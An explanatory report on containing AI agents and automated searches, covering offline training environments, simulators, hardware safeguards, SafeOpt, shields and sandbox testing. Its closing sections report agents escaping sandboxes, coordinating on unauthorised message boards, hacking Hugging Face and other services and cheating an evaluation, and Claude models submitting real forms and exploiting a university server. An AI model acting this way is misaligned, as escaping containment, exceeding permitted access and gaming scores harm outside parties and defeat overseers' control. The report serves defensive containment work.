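In the October announcement, OpenAI reported that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models (its most advanced ones) during training and had built what it calls an offline world, made up of saved copies of web pages and an index for searching them. An agent can enter a search query, open a result and follow links without contacting the original sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents also get browsers, tools for operating a computer, and places to run code, with no live connection. They may communicate only with authorised agents.

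IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI requires this containment boundary to hold even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to get past it. The company acknowledges that live internet access helps teach models to browse, but also gives a capable, misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) opportunities to affect systems outside their control.

OpenAI's own wording indicates that the offline world already existed by the incident on 20 September, although some press accounts present it as a response to that incident. A model got outside it through a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the boundary and resumed on 1 October. The copy of the web reduced the need for an internet connection, but keeping the model separate from the internet still depended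 on correct network settings.

"Offline" refers to what the models are allowed to reach, and the buildings may still have outside connections. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* notes that OpenAI's researchers still run experiments remotely. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, complete isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it did not specify what those safeguards would be.

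### Anthropic's restriction on evaluations

On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch the behaviour that prompted it, which included submitting real forms and exploiting a flaw in a university's server. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customers' products.

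Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. In tests, the new measures blocked all the cases Anthropic had found. This is weak evidence about future cases, because Anthropic already knew about the cases it tested.

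In one case, an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. A copy protects the original only if the model cannot reach the original. When a copy fails, the run should stop, even though this wastes the run and an agent with a live connection might have finished the task.

### The cost of disconnection

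If a cached web is good enough, an obvious next step is to air-gap the whole data centre, meaning to disconnect it from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then practically have to move into data centres in Iowa or elsewhere, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*. He called the overhead huge and was unsure that the added security would justify it, particularly for a company doing this alone.

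According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer argued in September that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments that models train in. Every change can open a connection that someone has to notice. The engineer still considered the problem tractable.

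RAND's report supports part of Adler's case. It concludes that highly isolated data centres can be built today with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. RAND's design is for running finished models. Fixed software would be much harder to accept in a research centre where people rewrite training environments every day.

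In October, OpenAI said that live internet access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". This is consistent with Adler's objection, which is to cutting off the researchers along with the models. OpenAI's arrangement cuts off only the models, so people don't have to move. But the boundary depends on software and settings that someone can get wrong, as happened in September. An air gap would prevent many such mistakes, though researchers would still carry code and results across it.

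Even the milder restriction slows research. OpenAI states that meeting its higher security standards for research environments has caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Anthropic's experience also suggests that some evaluations are hard to move off the live internet, because the public benchmarks developers use to compare models at web search run on it by default. Nobody outside OpenAI knows yet how models trained on the cached web will perform compared with those trained on the live web. Most automated searches don't face this trade-off, because their candidates don't need the internet.

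### Recordings, clones and imitations

Operators can replace outside systems in several ways. Suppose they run a search for a program that handles a shop's refund requests. The program has to look up orders in the shop's database and send money through a payment service, and the operators don't want a million untested versions doing that with real accounts.

The simplest stand-in is a set of recorded responses. The operator saves the payment service's responses to past requests and returns the saved response whenever a candidate sends the same request. The responses are real, and every candidate gets the same ones, so their scores are comparable. But the recordings don't cover new requests, and they don't change when the candidate acts. If a program sends a refund and then requests the account balance, it gets the old balance. It may then treat the refund as failed and send it again. OpenAI's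 cached web has the same limits, at least for pages that are only saved copies.

An operator can run a working copy of a service, such as a shop, that is filled with invented customers and money and keeps track of changes. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. Agents can buy things and post messages there, and the operator can restore the sites afterwards. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. It includes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 tests of whether hostile text in the data, such as an instruction hidden in an email, can make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. Agents can make mistakes safely in both, but someone has to build every service and keep it similar to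 the original.

An LLM can imitate a service that nobody has built. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called ToolEmu that does this. A developer writes a description of a tool, including the inputs it accepts and the errors it can return. When an agent uses the tool, an LLM writes a plausible response based on the description, the agent's earlier actions and the new request. Another LLM then reads the whole record and judges whether the agent did anything risky. In one mode, the imitating LLM creates situations in which a careless action would do harm, such as two customers with nearly the same name.

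Ruan and colleagues covered 36 sets of tools this way and wrote 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world. The researchers also reproduced six of the seven severe failures they tried on a real command line. If an automated search rejected every candidate that failed such a test, about three in ten rejections would be mistakes, which is acceptable when candidates are easy to generate. The 68.8% doesn't measure how many dangerous actions ToolEmu missed, and those matter more for bounding damage.

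LLMs have improved greatly since then, and researchers now combine imitation with other methods. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces a large collection of online services, many of which had stopped working, with saved responses where they exist and LLM-written ones where they don't. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained agents against an LLM that predicts how an environment will respond to each action. On WebArena's tasks, these agents outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%. WebArena is itself a set of copies, so the result shows that skills can carry over from an imitation to a copy, which is an easier step than moving to the live web.

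Physics simulators stand in for real machines and materials. To simulate a robot, the program stores the position and speed of each part, then repeatedly calculates the forces and moves everything forward by a fraction of a second. Contact is the hardest thing to simulate accurately. When a real finger presses on a block, both deform slightly and the friction depends on dust and wear, so simulators use simplified rules.

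### Two errors a simulator can make

A simulator can pass a candidate that fails in reality because the simulator lacks something that matters in the real world. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. They trained programs in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand, then counted how many target positions each reached in a row on a real hand, up to 50. One program learned the task in a simulator with fixed physical properties, but on the real hand it reached no targets in six of ten trials and averaged 1.1.

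A simulator can also reward a candidate for exploiting its flaws. Karl Sims warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolution in simulated physics would inevitably find any error that gave a creature free energy. OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019) describes a later case in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders built shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then found that a weakness in how the simulator handled contact let them push the ramps out of the playing area, an excellent strategy in the game that would be useless with real ramps and walls.

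Search makes both errors worse because it picks the candidates with the highest simulated scores. Suppose candidates' true scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds an independent random error of the same size. The best of a million candidates will have a simulated score of about 6.9, but its true score will average only half that. Now suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw that adds ten points to its simulated score. One of the roughly ten candidates that do this will almost certainly win. Its simulated score will be about 12 but its true score only about 1, so a flaw that affects 0.001% of candidates is enough to make the search choose a poor one.

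Working in simulations may also affect how well an agent recognizes the real internet. In its assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The assessment doesn't establish that earlier simulated tasks caused this. But an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may act as if its actions have no consequences, so a realistic copy is safer inside a boundary that would still contain the agent if the copy turned out to be real.

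### Making simulators more reliable

One remedy is to vary the simulator. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained another version of their program while randomly changing properties such as friction, weight and the size of the block. A strategy that depends on one exact value of friction then fails most of the time, so the program has to learn one that works across the range. On the real hand, this version averaged 18.8 successes in a row. The improvement took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three for training without the variation.

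Using several different simulators also helps against exploitation. If the search in the numerical example averaged scores from five simulators with independent errors, the true score of its winner would rise from about 3.4 to 4.4 when no flaw was available. A ten-point flaw in one of the five would add only two points to the average, which is usually too little to win. Flaws that all five share would remain, which is a real concern if the same team wrote all the simulators or the same LLM imitates every tool.

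Comparing a simulator with real data shows where it is wrong. The operator of the refund search could take 1,000 real exchanges with the payment service and check how often the clone gives the same answer. If the clone is wrong in 1% of exchanges and the errors are independent, a task with 50 exchanges has a 39% chance of including at least one error. The comparison also has to continue during the search, because past exchanges come from ordinary use, and a candidate that exploits a flaw is likely to send requests that no ordinary customer would.

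The simulator's remaining errors may appear only in reality, so a search benefits from a few supervised real trials. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) builds these trials into the search. It tests a few simulated controllers on a real robot, compares the robot's behaviour with the simulation, and uses the results to predict how well the other controllers would transfer to the robot. The search then favours controllers that do well on both simulated performance and predicted transfer. This steers it away from behaviour that the simulator gets wrong, without testing every candidate on the robot.

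Each real trial needs its own limit on harm. The refund program could start with an operator-owned account holding $20, with a person approving every payment. Thirty such trials could lose at most $600. They would probably reveal a fault that affects one refund in five, but have only about a 3% chance of revealing one that affects one in a thousand.

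## Experiments on chips, robots and laboratory equipment

Rollback is much less useful when a candidate controls a physical device. A snapshot can restore files and memory, but not a burnt chip or a bent robot arm. Even a harmless run changes the equipment slightly, because motors wear, batteries age and chemicals are used up. Destroying the whole environment after each run would mean buying new equipment.

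Operators therefore have to prevent more of the harm in advance. They can choose equipment that no candidate can damage, or restrict the commands that reach the equipment.

### Circuits evolved on a real chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users can rewire electronically by loading a file called a bitstream. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search on such a chip for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The search could rewire a 100-cell corner of the chip, whose configuration took 1,800 bits to describe.

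The search started with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip as a circuit, played ten half-second tones and measured the output voltage. The best circuit was kept unchanged for the next generation, and the other 49 were mixed and mutated copies of the better circuits. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

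Thompson could leave the search alone because no arrangement of the cells could damage this chip, a Xilinx XC6216. On some other chips, a bitstream can connect two outputs to each other. If one is high and the other low, current flows directly between them and may overheat the chip. All internal connections on the XC6216 run in one direction, which makes this impossible, much as Koza's protected division prevents division-by-zero errors. Thompson also reset the chip before every test to clear any conditions left over from the previous circuit.

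The final circuit worked, but it performed worse if Thompson held certain cells at a fixed value, even though those cells had no connected path to the output. He suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. This did no damage, but it shows that a search can produce a physical candidate that depends on connections its designers never intended, so blocking the known connections may not isolate it.

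### A restricted layer on later chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family, and its later chips lacked some of the features that had made the XC6200 suitable for evolution. Levi and Guccione (1999) warned that, on the mainstream chips they used, only a small share of bit patterns produced working circuits and others might permanently damage the chip. Salvador, Otero and colleagues, in *Implementation Techniques for Evolvable HW Systems*, ruled out random changes to the bitstreams of current chips because such changes "may damage the device".

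It is less clear how often this would happen, because Salvador and colleagues give no failure rate and the risk depends on the chip. In the forum thread *FPGA damage from bad bitstream*, Craven (2007) asked whether a bad bitstream could permanently harm a Xilinx chip. One user replied that he had ruined two older chips while developing software to load them. Another suggested that the newer Virtex family no longer allowed two outputs to be connected in this way. Though anecdotal, these replies are a reason not to assume that all later chips are equally fragile. Deliberate damage is a separate concern, and Hadzic, Udani and Smith warned in *FPGA Viruses* that malicious users could create the hardware equivalent of a computer virus.

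Suppose that one random bitstream in 10,000 destroyed a $50 chip. A search with 250,000 tests would destroy about 25 chips, at a cost of $1,250. Many operators could afford that, but a replacement chip may not behave like the old one. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same oscillator onto four chips of one model under the same indoor conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6%. A circuit that had evolved to suit the quirks of a destroyed chip might therefore score badly on its replacement, and the search would lose some of its progress.

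Researchers can avoid the danger by putting a virtual chip on top of the real one. In *Bridging the Genotype-Phenotype Mapping for Digital FPGAs*, Haddow and Tufte first set up a Virtex chip as a grid of identical blocks. Each block reads signals from its four neighbours and its own previous output, then looks up its next output in a 32-entry table. The search then changes only the tables. A bad table gives wrong outputs, but it can't connect two outputs because the wiring between blocks is fixed and leads only from outputs to inputs.

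Salvador and colleagues compared a virtual layer with a method that loads ready-made modules into fixed positions on the chip. They used both to search for image filters on a grid of 16 elements, each of which could perform one of 16 functions. Including the choices of input and output, this allowed about 3 × 10^27 designs, which is far fewer than the roughly 10^542 patterns that 1,800 free bits allow, but still far more than any search could test.

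The virtual layer could load a new design in 0.4 microseconds, while changing a single module took about 16 microseconds. However, the extra switches in the virtual layer halved the filter's maximum clock speed, from 200 to 100 MHz. The two effects nearly cancelled out during the search, which took about 8% longer with the virtual layer. The lower speed matters more afterwards, because an accepted filter runs at the slower clock speed for as long as it stays in the virtual layer.

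Safety was only one reason for this change in method. Whitley and colleagues say research like Thompson's stopped because the XC6200 was no longer available and manufacturers kept their bitstream formats secret. They returned to direct evolution on a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40, after other engineers had worked out its format. They still restricted which bits the search could change, mainly to reduce the number of possible circuits. The same restriction can make a search safer and faster, but it may also exclude unusual designs like Thompson's.

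### Hardware sandboxes

In chip design, a hardware sandbox is a set of circuits that surround an untrusted component, check what it does and isolate it from the rest of the chip. Companies often build chips from other firms' components, which they may be unable to inspect fully. Bobda, Mead and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Sandboxing*, proposed hardware sandboxes as a defence against hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a component.

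*Synthesis of Hardware Sandboxes for Trojan Mitigation in Systems on Chip* (2017) explains how to generate hardware sandboxes automatically. The designer writes rules for how a component should behave, for example that it may send data only after receiving a request. A tool turns each rule into a checker, a small circuit that follows the component's signals step by step. The component sits in a separate part of the chip and uses virtual versions of shared resources. If it breaks a rule, the sandbox can cut it off from the rest of the system.

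A virtual layer prevents dangerous designs from being expressed, while a hardware sandbox allows any design and checks its behaviour. Like Schneider's monitors, the sandbox's checkers can't detect whether a permitted signal reveals a secret. In the 2017 tests, the sandboxes detected every trojan in a public collection, but this doesn't establish how the method would do against a trojan designed to obey all the written rules.

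The isolation itself can also have flaws. Nokes, Amberiadis and colleagues point out in *Verifying Hardware Resource Isolation Using Mandatory Access Control* that existing checks of isolation between parts of a chip are incomplete, and are more likely to miss a flaw as the hardware gets larger. A checker that monitors one route to memory gives little protection if the component can reach memory by another route.

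### Graphics processors

Code for graphics processors (GPUs) is a popular target for automated search because small improvements can save a lot of computing time. Faulty code rarely destroys a GPU, but it can freeze the GPU or corrupt data in its memory.

An endless loop may keep the GPU busy after the program that started it has stopped responding. The evaluator should therefore run each candidate in its own process and let a separate program end that process at the time limit. Ending the process usually frees the GPU. If it doesn't, the operator has to reset the card or restart the machine, which also interrupts any other work on the card. Suppose one candidate in 50 hangs, and each hang takes up a minute of waiting and half a minute for the reset. A search with 1,000 candidates would lose half an hour, which is acceptable if nobody else needs the card.

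GPU errors can also appear late. The main processor hands the GPU a task and carries on with other work, so it may not detect a fault until it next contacts the GPU. If the evaluator has started the next candidate by then, it may attribute the fault to the wrong one. The evaluator should therefore wait for the GPU to finish before recording a score. On Nvidia's GPUs, an invalid memory access usually makes the GPU unusable for the process that caused it until that process restarts, so one bad access would make all the candidates sharing that process fail.

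Corrupted data is harder to notice than a crash. If the evaluator computes the correct answer on the GPU and then runs a candidate in the same process, a candidate that writes past the end of its list could overwrite that answer. Another might write nothing and still pass, because the memory set aside for its output still contains the correct answer from earlier. The evaluator can prevent both errors by keeping the correct answer outside the candidate's process and filling the output memory with wrong values before each test.

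Containers give only limited protection when candidates run on a GPU. A container normally reaches the GPU through the host's driver, which is large and runs partly in the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver could let a candidate escape. An operator can instead assign the whole GPU to a virtual machine with its own driver. Some data-centre GPUs can also be divided into partitions with separate memory and processing units. Partitioning keeps candidates from overwriting each other's data, but a fault that requires resetting the whole card would still interrupt every partition.

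### Finding safe settings with SafeOpt

Robots need a different approach, because a robot that can't damage itself or its surroundings may be too weak to be useful. The operator has to work out which settings are safe enough to try. SafeOpt, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), starts from settings already known to be safe and gradually expands outwards.

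Each setting *x* has an unknown score *f*(*x*), and a setting is safe if its score is at least some threshold *h*. For a robot, the score might measure how closely it follows a planned path. SafeOpt assumes that the score changes by at most *L* points per unit of distance between settings, the same Lipschitz condition that Liaw and Plaut used for rewards. If the operator has tested *x*, another setting *x*′ is certainly safe when

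*f*(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

Suppose a tested setting scores 5 points above the safety threshold, a safety margin of 5, and the margin changes by at most 2 points per unit of distance between settings. The margin can't reach zero in less than 5/2 = 2.5 units, so every setting up to 2.5 units away is safe. The robot can now try a setting at that distance. If the margin there is 4, the next 2 units are also safe, and the known safe range extends to 4.5 units from the starting point. If the margin there is 0, the robot can't extend the range from that setting.

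Real measurements contain noise, so SafeOpt uses a cautious estimate of each score. If the measured margin is 5 but the true one could be as low as 4, SafeOpt certifies only settings within 2 units. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. SafeOpt then tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe range.

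This method can miss the best setting. Suppose settings from 0 to 4 and from 8 to 12 are safe, but everything between them would crash the robot. If the known safe settings are all in the lower range, the search can't cross the gap, even if the best setting is in the upper range. SafeOpt is therefore guaranteed only to approach the best setting it can reach safely, and only with high probability. An operator who allows a 5% chance of an unsafe test must still be able to tolerate the damage from one.

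Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. The same 5% can be reasonable for film recommendations and unacceptable for spinal stimulation, because an unsafe recommendation annoys a viewer while an unsafe stimulation setting could hurt a patient.

### If the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose the margin in the example can change by 4 points per unit instead of 2. It could then reach zero after 1.25 units and fall to −5 after 2.5. SafeOpt would have certified every setting between those distances as safe, but any of them might be unsafe. The search would also be likely to try them early. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe range, where SafeOpt tends to explore.

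Assuming too high a rate is safer. If the operator assumes 4 and the true rate is 2, the first test certifies only 1.25 units in each direction, so the search stays safe but needs more tests. If the assumed rate is very high, the steps may become too small for the search to make progress.

Tests can show that an assumed rate is too low, but not that it is high enough. If two settings one unit apart have margins of 5 and 1, the margin must change at a rate of at least 4 somewhere between them. If both have a margin of 5, the margin might still drop sharply and recover between them. Sharp drops can happen in practice, because a small increase in how strongly a robot corrects its errors can turn steady flight into growing oscillations. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists how to estimate an unknown rate as an open question.

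The quadrotor study changed SafeOpt so that the user doesn't have to give a rate. The modified algorithm treats a setting as safe if the Gaussian process predicts that its score is very likely above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several limits at once, so a search could limit a robot's speed and its distance from the planned path separately. Both versions still need a starting setting known to be safe.

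Without the rate, SafeOpt's safety guarantee depends on an assumption about the statistical model. The true score must stay within β × σ of the model's prediction for every setting in every round, where σ is the model's uncertainty and β is a multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that a valid β depends on a mathematical measure of how complicated the unknown score function is. People can rarely work out a limit on this measure from what they know about the robot.

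As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for β, which invalidates the safety guarantee, though the robots in those experiments may still have been safe. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety relies on the Lipschitz rate rather than a limit on the complexity measure. In their experiments, it was safe and outperformed the existing method on several kinds of function. An engineer can at least relate a rate of change to a robot's physical behaviour, although a wrong rate is still dangerous.

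SafeOpt also treats the score function as fixed, but robots wear. A setting that was safe with a new battery and clean joints may be unsafe a month later. Restoring the software doesn't reverse the wear, so the operator has to repeat some tests or leave a larger safety margin.

### Shields and backup controllers

SafeOpt chooses which settings to test, but a robot can also take an unsafe action partway through a run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) add a shield, a program that checks each action against a safety rule. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. To build it, designers need a precise rule and a model of how the relevant parts of the world respond to the learner's actions.

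A shield often has to act well before the rule would be broken. Suppose a program controls a valve that fills a 100-litre tank at up to 2 litres a second. The shield checks the level once a second, and the valve takes three seconds to close. If the shield leaves the valve open at 93 litres, the level could reach 95 by the next check. Water could then keep flowing at the full rate while the valve closes, bringing the level to 101. The shield must therefore close the valve whenever the level is above 92 litres. If the true flow is 3 litres a second, the same shield could let the tank overflow.

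Stopping the program, as Schneider's monitors do, may not be enough for a physical system. A quadcopter whose program stops will fall. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, keeps a simple, trusted controller as a backup. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitoring program tracks its state. When the machine gets close to a state from which the backup could no longer recover, the monitoring program switches control to the simple controller.

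For example, suppose a quadcopter is descending at 6 metres a second and the trusted controller can slow it by 3 metres a second every second. It needs 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. If switching controllers takes half a second, the quadcopter falls another 3 metres in that time, so the trusted controller must take over at least 9 metres above the ground. At 12 metres a second, it would have to take over at least 30 metres up. The switching rule must therefore depend on speed as well as height, which makes it more precise than the fixed safe altitude in Amodei and colleagues' quadcopter example.

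Simplex doesn't require proof that the complex controller is safe, so a search can keep changing it. The trusted controller, the switching program and the sensors they use still have to work. The candidate should also not be able to control any of them, for the same reason that The AI Scientist should not have been able to edit its time limit.

Both methods can distort the search. A candidate that repeatedly flies towards the ground may get a good score because the trusted controller rescues it every time. The evaluator should record each intervention and count it against the candidate. Otherwise, the search might accept a controller that works only with its safety system, and someone might later use it without that system.

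### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, a search proposes recipes or measurements, and machines carry them out. A bad recipe can break a glass vessel, use up a rare sample or start a fire. SafeOpt may be a poor fit for some of these searches because chemical reactions can change abruptly. A mixture that warms gently at one temperature may heat itself uncontrollably at a slightly higher one. A safety margin measured at one setting is therefore of little use for judging nearby settings unless chemists know how fast the margin can change.

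Operators can combine several limits. A program can reject any recipe that exceeds a maximum temperature or uses ingredients that are dangerous together. An interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds, can cut power to the heater whenever the door is open. A separate temperature switch can turn the heater off if the control software fails. The search should not be able to change the interlock or the switch.

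Using small quantities limits the harm from a reaction even if nobody predicted it. If the available ingredients can't release more than 3 kilojoules per gram in any combination, one gram can release at most enough heat to warm about 10 millilitres of water from 20 to 90 °C. This limit covers only heat. Even a gram of some substances can be dangerously toxic, so the operator also needs ventilation and a list of forbidden products.

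The total still has to be limited across runs. If a robot leaves each used vial on the same rack, a thousand one-gram experiments put a kilogram of material in one place, where a single fire could reach all of it. Regularly removing the waste is part of restoring a clean state.

Using several safeguards helps only if they don't all fail together. If a temperature limit in software and a separate switch each fail once in 1,000 dangerous runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail in about one dangerous run in a million. But if both rely on the same thermometer and it breaks, neither may turn off the heater when the vessel overheats. The operator can test for this by disconnecting one sensor while the vessel is empty and checking whether the other safeguard still turns off the heater.

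## Testing the boundary and stopping a run

Operators can test a sandbox before any candidate runs in it, when a failure would do no harm. Disconnecting a thermometer while the vessel is empty tests a safeguard in the same way. A boundary depends on many settings on many machines, which don't always behave as the operator intended.

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Inside the sandbox, the operator runs a harmless program that lists everything it can read, change and contact, and compares the list with the plan. Next, the operator tries the known ways out, for example by attempting to contact an outside server that the operator owns. Planted markers can then reveal leaks that the operator didn't think to test for. The operator repeats these steps after every change to the environment. Before the search starts, someone has to write down who may stop a run and when they must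 do so, because this is harder to agree on once stopping would waste a week of computing.

### SandboxEval

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, turned the first two steps into 51 small Python tests. They cite an industry survey in which 76% of containers made with the popular tool Docker ran with elevated privileges, so it is risky to assume a container has safe settings.

Nineteen of the tests check whether a program can find information that could help an attacker, such as other users' names or the contents of environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). Seventeen check whether it can create, change or delete files, or alter who has access to them. Eight check whether it can communicate with the outside world, for instance by email or cloud storage. The remaining seven cover attacks on the machine, such as filling its disk, gaining administrator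 rights or shutting it down.

A test that filled the disk would do damage if the sandbox were weak. Rabin and colleagues therefore proceeded as if the environment might be badly misconfigured. They ran the information tests directly, since these only read data. For the file tests, they checked whether the program had permission to change a file but did not change it. For the most dangerous actions, they used harmless substitutes. For example, a program that can write random data to a folder might be able to fill the disk, although a quota could stop it long before the disk was full.

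They tested one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. It runs untrusted code under gVisor, without administrator rights, and blocks all network traffic except to a few internal addresses. All the communication attempts and dangerous operations failed. But the tests revealed keys and network addresses in the environment variables, which led to a review of whether the code needed them.

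On a research laptop, every attempt to communicate or shut the machine down succeeded. This comparison also helps to validate the tests. SandboxEval records an action as denied if the test doesn't produce the expected result, so a buggy test could make a weak sandbox look strong. A test's failure in the sandbox is much better evidence that the sandbox blocked the action if the same test succeeds on an unprotected laptop.

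Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their 51 tests don't cover every possible attack, and that other platforms or programming languages might give different results. A sandbox could pass all 51 tests and still contain an unknown flaw.

### Markers that reveal a leak

Planted markers can reveal a leak even if the operator doesn't know how it happened. A marker is harmless data that should not appear in a particular place. In the search for a faster sorting routine, the operator could put a random 32-character string in a file outside the candidate's folder and look for it in the record of every run. If the string appears in an error message, some candidate has read a file that should have been out of reach.

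A fake password planted in the sandbox can reveal that information has leaked out. The password gives access to nothing, but the service it seems to belong to raises an alarm if anyone tries it. If each place holds a different fake password, the operator can tell where the leak started. The operator should also set off each alarm once on purpose to check that it works.

Markers detect only the leaks that involve them. Suppose five of the 100 passwords on a server are fake. A breach that takes one password at random has a 5% chance of taking a fake one, and a breach that takes ten has a 42% chance. A simple text search would miss a marker that a candidate had compressed. A system that models its own confinement might recognise a fake password and avoid using it. A marker found in the wrong place almost certainly means there has been a leak, but finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing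 leaked.

The results of both kinds of test apply only to the sandbox as it was on the day of the test. Suppose each change to a large research environment has a 0.5% chance of opening a route out. After 300 changes, there is a 78% chance that at least one has done so. With monthly tests, a new route would stay open for about two weeks on average. A test after every change could close it before the next run, if the test covers that route.

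### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's July incident began with an evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox and assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with each other. But the sandbox was connected to the package service, which had its own internet connection and contained previously unknown flaws.

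The first signs had appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the model that later drove the incident. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents in the package service, which gradually became an unauthorised message board. On 26 May, an agent got onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through another software flaw and had set up a new message board.

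Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They had also taken control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing platform. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face. Within OpenAI, agents gained full control of a research cluster, although the company says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

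OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began. By then, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

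The agents gained no points from any of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, which it didn't. Closing every leak that could raise a score would therefore not have removed their motive.

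Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined part of this account. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a hack that lasted several days and that agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The investigation is much weaker evidence about the signs that OpenAI missed in May and June, because they fell outside its main period.

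OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It also quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. In a later test, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, which the July agents had lacked.

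### Misconfigurations at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because the third-party test environment described earlier was misconfigured. A single attempt to contact an outside server from inside that environment before the evaluations started might have revealed the route to the internet. An operator who uses someone else's sandbox should repeat the tests instead of relying on the supplier's assurance.

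A misconfiguration also led to OpenAI's breach of 20 September, which happened during a training run. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it gained limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The known effects were much smaller than in July, but someone outside OpenAI received unauthorised messages.

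Detection was also much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to Diario TI, the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

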